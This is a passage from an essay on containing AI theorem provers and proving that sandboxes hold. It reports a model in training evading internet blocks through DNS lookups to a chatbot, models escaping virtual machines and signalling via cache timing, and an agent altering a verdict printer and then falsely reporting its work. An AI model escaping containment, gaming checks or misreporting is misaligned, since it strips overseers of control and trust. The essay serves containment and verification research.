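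The models run on their developers' servers, so cutting the containers off from the network does not secure the models' weights. Epoch AI published the accepted proofs, the rejected submissions and the checker's records. This is good scientific practice, but it makes public a lot of text that a dangerous prover could have written to influence its readers.

Provers sometimes look around their containers. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a prover called h1 tried to explore the computer's files through its connection to Lean. Its developers told it that it was isolated, to discourage these attempts and save computing. The exploration may have been innocent, since the files might have contained useful lemmas. Telling the prover this is a sensible way to save money, but it would do little to stop a prover that was trying to escape.

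### The September pause

AI developers face a harder version of the problem in their own research, because they train models more capable than the public ones and often want them to learn to use the web. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its isolation. The new controls, which were meant to stop a single compromised program from reaching the internet on its own, failed about a month after OpenAI described them.

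Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, a model in training was trying to identify a blogger from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. Its searches found nothing useful, and OpenAI's filter blocked its direct requests to outside websites. The model then found it could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

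To look up a name, a computer may have to send it to an outside server, so the name can carry a message. The model used a public service that forwards such messages to a chatbot. It asked a test question and received the answer "The capital of France is Paris", which confirmed that the route worked. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from its task. In the other four, it asked for ways to reach more of the web.

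This was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, because nobody had intended address lookups to carry questions to a chatbot. A domain name can have only about 250 characters, so if each question took one lookup, all 18 came to at most about 4,500 characters, too few for any practical upload limit to have stopped the questions.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe. Its assumptions were that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, though it was expected to. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

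OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It also decided never to resume training that model, even though the training had already penalised this behaviour.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own models attack the containment. It had left a few services for measurements, logs and authentication connected to the outside. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking models found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, some also escaped from virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and usually isolate programs better than containers do. Others exchanged messages by changing what was in a processor's cache, a small fast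 memory, and timing how long data took to load.

More reassuringly, OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI has since fixed many of the flaws, but according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, it considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. A prover with one theorem to work on would be easier to isolate, because it doesn't have to learn to browse and its operators could keep the monitoring inside the same sealed network.

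### The rules OpenAI adopted

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's new standard, under which the boundary around an agent must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This standard is close to the container specification given earlier, that C(b) is in A for every sequence of actions b. But OpenAI's evidence that it meets the standard comes from testing, which covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

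OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets different rules for research, staff use and public release. Research models run in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on a network with no live internet access. OpenAI relies heavily on containment at this stage because it is less sure of the models' aims, though it no longer relies on sandboxes alone. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it for practical work and give it access to the internet, Slack, company code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

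It is unclear which rules would apply to a proof search. A staff mathematician who asks an internal model to settle a conjecture is using it for practical work, so the looser rules for employees might apply. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture was in limited internal use when it acted outside its sandbox on other tasks, as OpenAI disclosed in July.

The company has also made it easier to stop a run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that controls whether each research job can keep getting output from a model. Every job that uses AI agents needs an approved safety case. A model's output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order, and if Control Room breaks down, all jobs lose access to their models.

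These 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's August rules set a target of 30 minutes for an alert after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This could therefore take about an hour, which is how long the model in the NanoGPT speedrun needed to find a way out of its sandbox. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so somebody has to separately stop any program the model has already started elsewhere.

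In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covered. At that rate, a prover on a $200 budget would need roughly another $40 for monitoring. That is a modest amount for a proof, but it adds up to a large sum over thousands of failed searches.

### The conditions behind the famous proofs

Developers have disclosed much less about the conditions under which AI produced the best-known mathematical results of 2026. Adamczewski discusses three announcements made before the Riemann proof: the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5, and ten results that OpenAI published together in August. The developers did not disclose which other problems they had tried or publish the prompts and conversations behind the results. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a success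 rate or tell how much people guided the search.

More is known about the human contribution to the Riemann proof than about the conditions Claude worked under. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, then guiding Claude to the right situation to try them in. There seems to be no public account of which tools Claude had during those six weeks, whether it could reach the internet, or what would have happened if it had tried.

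Disclosure probably differs because people who run a benchmark cut off the internet to stop models from copying answers, and they have to report this for anyone to believe the scores. Nobody suspected Claude of copying a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a website, so its network access was irrelevant to whether the proof was correct or new.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that people assessing AI mathematics should consider the whole process behind a result, including which model and tools the researchers used, the environment in which the proof was checked, how much computing the search took, and when people intervened. They want this record in order to judge what the AI contributed to mathematics. The same record would also help outsiders judge how well the developers had contained the prover if it included a list of the network connections open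 during the run and a log of any attempts to get around the limits.

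## Proving that the container holds

OpenAI's evidence that its containment holds comes from failed attacks. Mathematicians would not accept such evidence for a theorem. Operators would like a proof that the container works, checked by a machine just as the prover's output is. Such proofs are possible, but they are harder to get than proofs of theorems and depend on more assumptions.

### Why passed tests don't settle the matter

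Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, trace the difficulty to the logical form of two claims:

"This theorem has a proof" means that there is a text p that the checker accepts as a proof of it. "Nothing escapes from this sandbox" means that nothing gets out, whatever input the sandbox receives and however many steps it runs.

One example p is enough to establish the claim about the theorem, because anybody who has p can run the checker, and the check always finishes. Logicians call claims of this form Σ₁. The claim about the sandbox is Π₁. One counterexample can refute it, but passing tests can't establish it, because each test covers only one input and one number of steps, and no finite list of tests covers them all.

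Using a very capable AI as the tester doesn't change this. Suppose it tries attacks until its budget runs out and then reports "no escape found". Kang and Kim prove that any such procedure gives this answer for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI is. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions would give a method that correctly sorts every program into safe and unsafe. No such method exists, because a program could run some computation and escape only if the computation finishes. The method would then have to determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do.

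If a search for an escape misses one, operators then rely on a sandbox that isn't secure. This can do much more harm than a failed search for a proof, which only uses up a mathematician's budget. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face.

Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Operators could in principle examine every state of the machine. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible states, so in practice they can test only a tiny fraction.

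Tegmark and Omohundro conclude from a computer's finite number of states that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, it can be violated. This is right if proofs can be any length, but some could be as long as the list of states. If people don't find a proof that a container is safe, the container may leak, or the proof may be too long to find.

Turing's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that one particular container is safe. Operators can choose a container simple enough to prove things about.

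### From the program to the monitor

Kang and Kim argue that a sandbox still requires a universal claim, but about the sandbox rather than the program inside it. The sandbox acts as a monitor, which checks each action the program attempts and blocks any that the rules forbid. A monitor blocks only what passes through it, so somebody has to show that every path out of the sandbox passes through the monitor.

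This is the same substitution as specifying the container instead of the search. It is very good for the operators, because a monitor can be a short program that people understand.

### A gateway with two tools

Suppose a prover can reach the outside only through a small program, the gateway, which offers it two tools. One reads files from a mathematical library, and the other submits files to the checker:

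```
start:          sent = 0, opened = empty list
read(path):     if path begins with "/library/":
                    add path to opened and return the file
submit(file):   if sent + size(file) ≤ 1,000,000:
                    add size(file) to sent and release the file
anything else:  do nothing
```

The operators want to be sure that no more than a million bytes ever leave the container and that the prover never opens a file outside the library. Testing can't guarantee this, because even with only ten possible requests, the prover could make 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 requests.

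They can prove it with an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is:

> sent ≤ 1,000,000, and every path in opened begins with "/library/".

The proof goes through the lines of the program:

- At the start, sent is 0 and the list is empty, so the invariant is true.
- A read request adds a path only if it begins with "/library/", and it doesn't change sent.
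- A submit request raises sent to a total that the gateway has just confirmed is at most a million. If the file is too large, nothing changes.
- Any other request changes nothing.

If the invariant is true before a request, it is also true afterward, so it stays true after any number of requests. The proof covers sequences of requests that no tester would think of, and it requires no assumptions about the prover's goals or capabilities.

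Trying to prove an invariant also exposes mistakes. Suppose the programmer had made the gateway check only that sent ≤ 1,000,000 before releasing a file. Tests with a few small files would pass, but the proof would fail at the submit step, because the gateway would still release a 500,000-byte file when sent is 999,999.

However, the proof establishes only the invariant, and the gateway can still leak. The path "/library/../secrets.txt" satisfies the invariant because it begins with "/library/", but on most systems the two dots mean "go up one folder", so this request opens a file outside the library.

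### A verified agent framework

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to working software. It verifies the central part of PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. Such a framework carries out the actions a language model chooses.

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the AI as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type "action". Since the code doesn't specify how the procedure chooses, the verifier has to consider every action the type allows. A proof that succeeds this way holds for any model, however capable or hostile.

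The policy is a condition on four things: the framework's state before a step, the action the AI chose, the effect the framework produced, and the state afterward. If the framework rejects an action, the model records a step with no effect. PocketFlow's interface had four kinds of action, and the policy required three things:

- The agent reads files only inside its workspace.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
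- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

Moon and Varshney use two mathematical models of the framework. The abstract one is simple enough that the policy is fairly easy to prove. The detailed one follows what PocketFlow actually does. A refinement proof connects them by showing that:

1. the two models start in matching states;
2. for every step of the detailed model, the abstract model has a step with the same action, a matching effect and a matching state afterward;
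3. if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

Every run of the detailed model, whatever its length, then matches a run of the abstract model step by step, and so obeys the policy throughout. Dafny compiled the verified program to Python. Moon and Varshney also tested the Python version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted effects.

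The proof's guarantee holds only if the components in its trusted base work correctly. These include the policy, the rules for matching the two models, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's choices to the framework. The trusted base does not include the AI, its training or its instructions.

Whether the theorem applies to a real agent depends mostly on an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Every effect that the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the modelled interface and appear in the model as an event. If the agent can open a network connection outside that interface, or exploit a fault in Python or the operating system, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover what the agent does.

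The assumption is hardest to satisfy with the tools that provers usually have. Moon and Varshney warn that if an interface offers a general command line, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever limits that command line. The same is true of a tool that builds Lean files, since building a Lean file can run arbitrary code. For a prover like those in OEIS Open, a proved gateway would help only if the machine running Lean were also well isolated.

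That isolation usually depends on Linux. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had been in Linux for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. They recommend using a sandbox with the verified framework, but they classify the assurance that the sandbox itself provides as empirical.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The operating-system kernel seL4 comes with much stronger assurance. It is a microkernel, which does only the most basic jobs of an operating system, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct. A later account by Klein, Andronick and colleagues adds a proof that the binary code, which the processor runs, behaves as the C code specifies.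 This largely removes the need to trust the compiler.

A kernel that follows its specification can still leak information if the specification allows it. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) therefore proved in *seL4* that the seL4 kernel enforces a form of noninterference, in which programs can influence one another only along routes that the configuration permits. Their proof applies to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code, whereas earlier proofs of this kind had not covered the finished code of an operating-system kernel.

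This is close to what a prover's operators need. They could configure one route, from the prover to the checker, and have a proof that the kernel provides no other. According to seL4's white paper, seL4 can also act as a hypervisor, which runs whole operating systems in virtual machines. The prover could then use ordinary Linux tools inside a virtual machine, though operators would have to make sure the proofs cover the processor and configuration they use.

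The information-flow proof covers what programs can read from memory and receive in messages, but its model of the kernel doesn't include how long anything takes. A prover could therefore send a message by slowing down a neighbouring program in a pattern, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The models that OpenAI set to attack its containment in September 2026 exchanged messages similarly, by timing a processor's cache.

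At a hundred bits a second, such a channel could carry more than three megabytes in 72 hours without going through the gateway described above. That is three times the gateway's total limit.

Klein and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how long the kernel's operations can take. This is useful for aircraft and medical devices, but it doesn't close the channel, because timing can still vary below the limit and carry a message. The simplest remedy is to give the prover a computer it shares with nobody and release its answer at a fixed time.

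### Hardware with proved properties

Every proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove properties of the hardware too. They propose a secure chip that would check that an action meets a formal specification before the device could carry it out.

Some of the plan's ideas would be useful for containment even without the rest of it. A processor could be built to need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working, so that operators could stop a prover by withholding them. It could also erase its secret keys if its sensors detected tampering.

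In 2023, most of this was a list of research problems. A proof is about a mathematical model, and a physical device only approximates one, so somebody has to bound the error. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, which is a very demanding goal. They also describe an attack that uses a capacitor hidden in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design wouldn't reveal a part that somebody added at the factory.

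Self-destructing hardware also has a drawback, because an attacker could trigger it to disable the device. For now, operators can be more confident that a machine has no network cable than that its processor has no hidden parts.

### Where the risk remains

Suppose the operators have a proof that their container holds, and a checker has accepted it. Kang and Kim identify four ways the container could still fail: the checker could be faulty, the theory could be inconsistent, the definitions could be wrong, or the model could differ from the deployed system.

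**The checker.** Lean's developers repaired at least five flaws in 2026 that allowed a proof of a false statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describe them. Two independent checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, help to show how serious each one was:

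| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, repaired July 22 | A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel | Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs |
| Kernel, repaired July 28 | A specially built proof, which could also get past comparator | nanoda, unless the proof exploited a separate bug there too |
| Kernel, repaired September 14 | A specially built proof | nanoda |
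| Kernel, also repaired September 14 | A specially built proof | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Lean's runtime, repaired September 14 | A specially built proof and at least 18 gigabytes of free memory | Any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

These flaws matter when a proof's author is trying to deceive the checker, but they would not trouble a mathematician who checks only honest work.

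AI helped find all five. A researcher found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's internal models found the three repaired in September. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of the remaining bug. Ramana Kumar had produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, with AI assistance, and this exposed the bug. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

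People reported the flaws and the developers fixed them, which is mostly good news. But a dangerous prover that found another flaw could keep it for later. Running Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean together would probably have stopped a proof that relied on any one of the five flaws. This combination would be less reliable against a proof that exploited several at once, as Kumar's could.

**The theory.** A sound checker confirms that the proof follows from the axioms, but contradictory axioms would prove any claim. Kang and Kim show that, for a claim like "nothing escapes", the operators only need the theory to be consistent. Suppose the theory proved this claim although an escape was possible. The escape would be a specific finite run, so the theory could also prove that it happens. The theory would then prove both the claim and its negation, which a consistent theory can't do.

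Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. This is probably the operators' smallest concern, because all proofs in one theory depend on the same assumption of consistency, and logicians have looked for contradictions in the standard theories for about a century without finding one.

A proof that the gateway meets its specification is of little use if the specification's definitions don't rule out escape. The path with two dots was one example. Moon and Varshney's theorem also states its rule about files as a condition on how the path begins, so something else has to handle paths with two dots first.

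Moon and Varshney found another failure of this kind in their own work. They had language models write most of the specifications and proofs, starting from a template with a list of the agent's tool calls. One test program read documents instead of calling tools, and the template had no way to represent that. When the language model could see the program, it left the list of tool calls empty. Because that list was empty, the rule that every tool call must be approved was true but restricted nothing. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic tests for poor specifications missed the problem.

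When the language model had to write the rule without seeing the program, it recorded each document as a tool call, and the rule worked. Moon and Varshney had hidden the program for a related reason, to stop the language model from writing a specification that just redescribed the code.

Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a proof that a container holds is useful only if its model matches the deployed system. OpenAI's sandbox in July had one component with limited internet access, a registry from which agents could fetch software packages. According to Kang and Kim, the tests treated it as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make the real registry send requests of its own. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have got out.

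No proof checker can find such a gap, since the proof is about the model. Somebody has to compare the model with the actual machines. Testing is still useful for this, because an attack that succeeds against the real system but is impossible in the model shows where the two differ.

### When the prover writes the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind seL4 as "gargantuan" and want AI to do such work instead. The best available candidate might be the same prover that is going into the container.

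A valid proof that the container holds is just as good if a hostile AI wrote it. But a hostile AI would have a reason to search for a flaw in the checker or to propose a misleading definition. It would also have to run before the proof existed, when nobody yet knew whether the container would hold.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) shows how much people can do without trusting the AI that writes the proofs. AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for a set of verified checkers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. Philipp froze each specification after review so that the agents writing the program couldn't weaken it to make their work easier.

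The project had its own circular problem, because the tool that verified its checkers could also be wrong. The agents verified their fast checkers with Verus, a tool for Rust programs. Verus relies on z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If z3 reports that the conditions for a violation can't all be true, Verus accepts the program. But z3 has had dozens of bugs that made its answers wrong, and a plain "no" gives people no reasoning to inspect. Dafny also relies on z3, so Moon and Varshney's proof has the same weakness.

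Philipp had the agents change z3 so that it produced a certificate for each "no", and then ran the certificates through the new checkers. These included the certificates from the checkers' own verification. A faulty checker could approve a faulty argument for its own correctness, so each certificate also had to pass a checker that the agents had proved correct without Verus, in Isabelle, an older proof assistant with its own kernel. All 3,726 of z3's answers in the test set passed.

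Philipp's agents wrote checkers whose correctness depends on Isabelle's kernel, which people wrote. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that people must write the proof checker therefore still holds for the kernel, although the agents' checkers seem to break it.

Philipp then tested the set-up with deliberate attacks. The LRAT checker, which handles one type of certificate, rejected all five false certificates, but 14 of 17 attacks got past the tools that guarded the rest of the process. For example, agents could not change a frozen specification with an editing tool, but they could change it from the command line. One agent altered the function that prints the verdict so that it could report a rejected proof as verified, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

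After repairs, the guards stopped all 17. But the guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could find another way to change a protected file and the record that protects it. Philipp leaves this to future work on sandboxing. So an AI needs to be contained even when it carries out a process designed to trust no AI.

Philipp also points out that a back door allowed by the specification would pass every automatic check. For example, a specification might require a checker to accept only valid proofs without forbidding it to copy its input elsewhere. The gateway's specification limits how many bytes leave but not when they leave. A prover that wrote the gateway could build in a delay that carried a message, and the proof would still be valid.

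Operators can avoid the circle by doing things in this order:

1. People write the container's specification and list every connection that the real machines have. Independent reviewers look for counterexamples. The operators then store the specification where no AI system can change it.
2. People, or an AI system too weak to do serious harm, write the gateway and its proof. An AI system doing this work runs on a disconnected machine, and only a file comes out.
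3. The operators check the proof with several independent checkers, on machines that its author never had access to. They compare the installed container with the model and attack it.
4. They start the dangerous prover.

Kang and Kim similarly recommend building such systems to have a safety proof before deployment, instead of building them first and trying to prove safety later. The seL4 proofs are a good starting point for operators because they were finished years before any AI system could have tampered with them.

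The weak point is that operators must judge whether the AI system in step 2 is harmless, because no proof establishes this. That judgement is easier if they choose a container that needs only a modest prover. For example, Dafny verified each part of Moon and Varshney's small framework in under three seconds, and a person can check the invariant for the two-tool gateway by hand.

A dangerous prover could later help design a better container. Its proof would count as much as anyone else's, but people would have to write or review the new specification with particular care. The prover would have to stay in the old container until the new one had gone through the first three steps.

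If the weaker system fails to find a proof, the operators won't know whether the container leaks or the proof is too hard. They can then remove a tool or a connection and try again with the simpler container.
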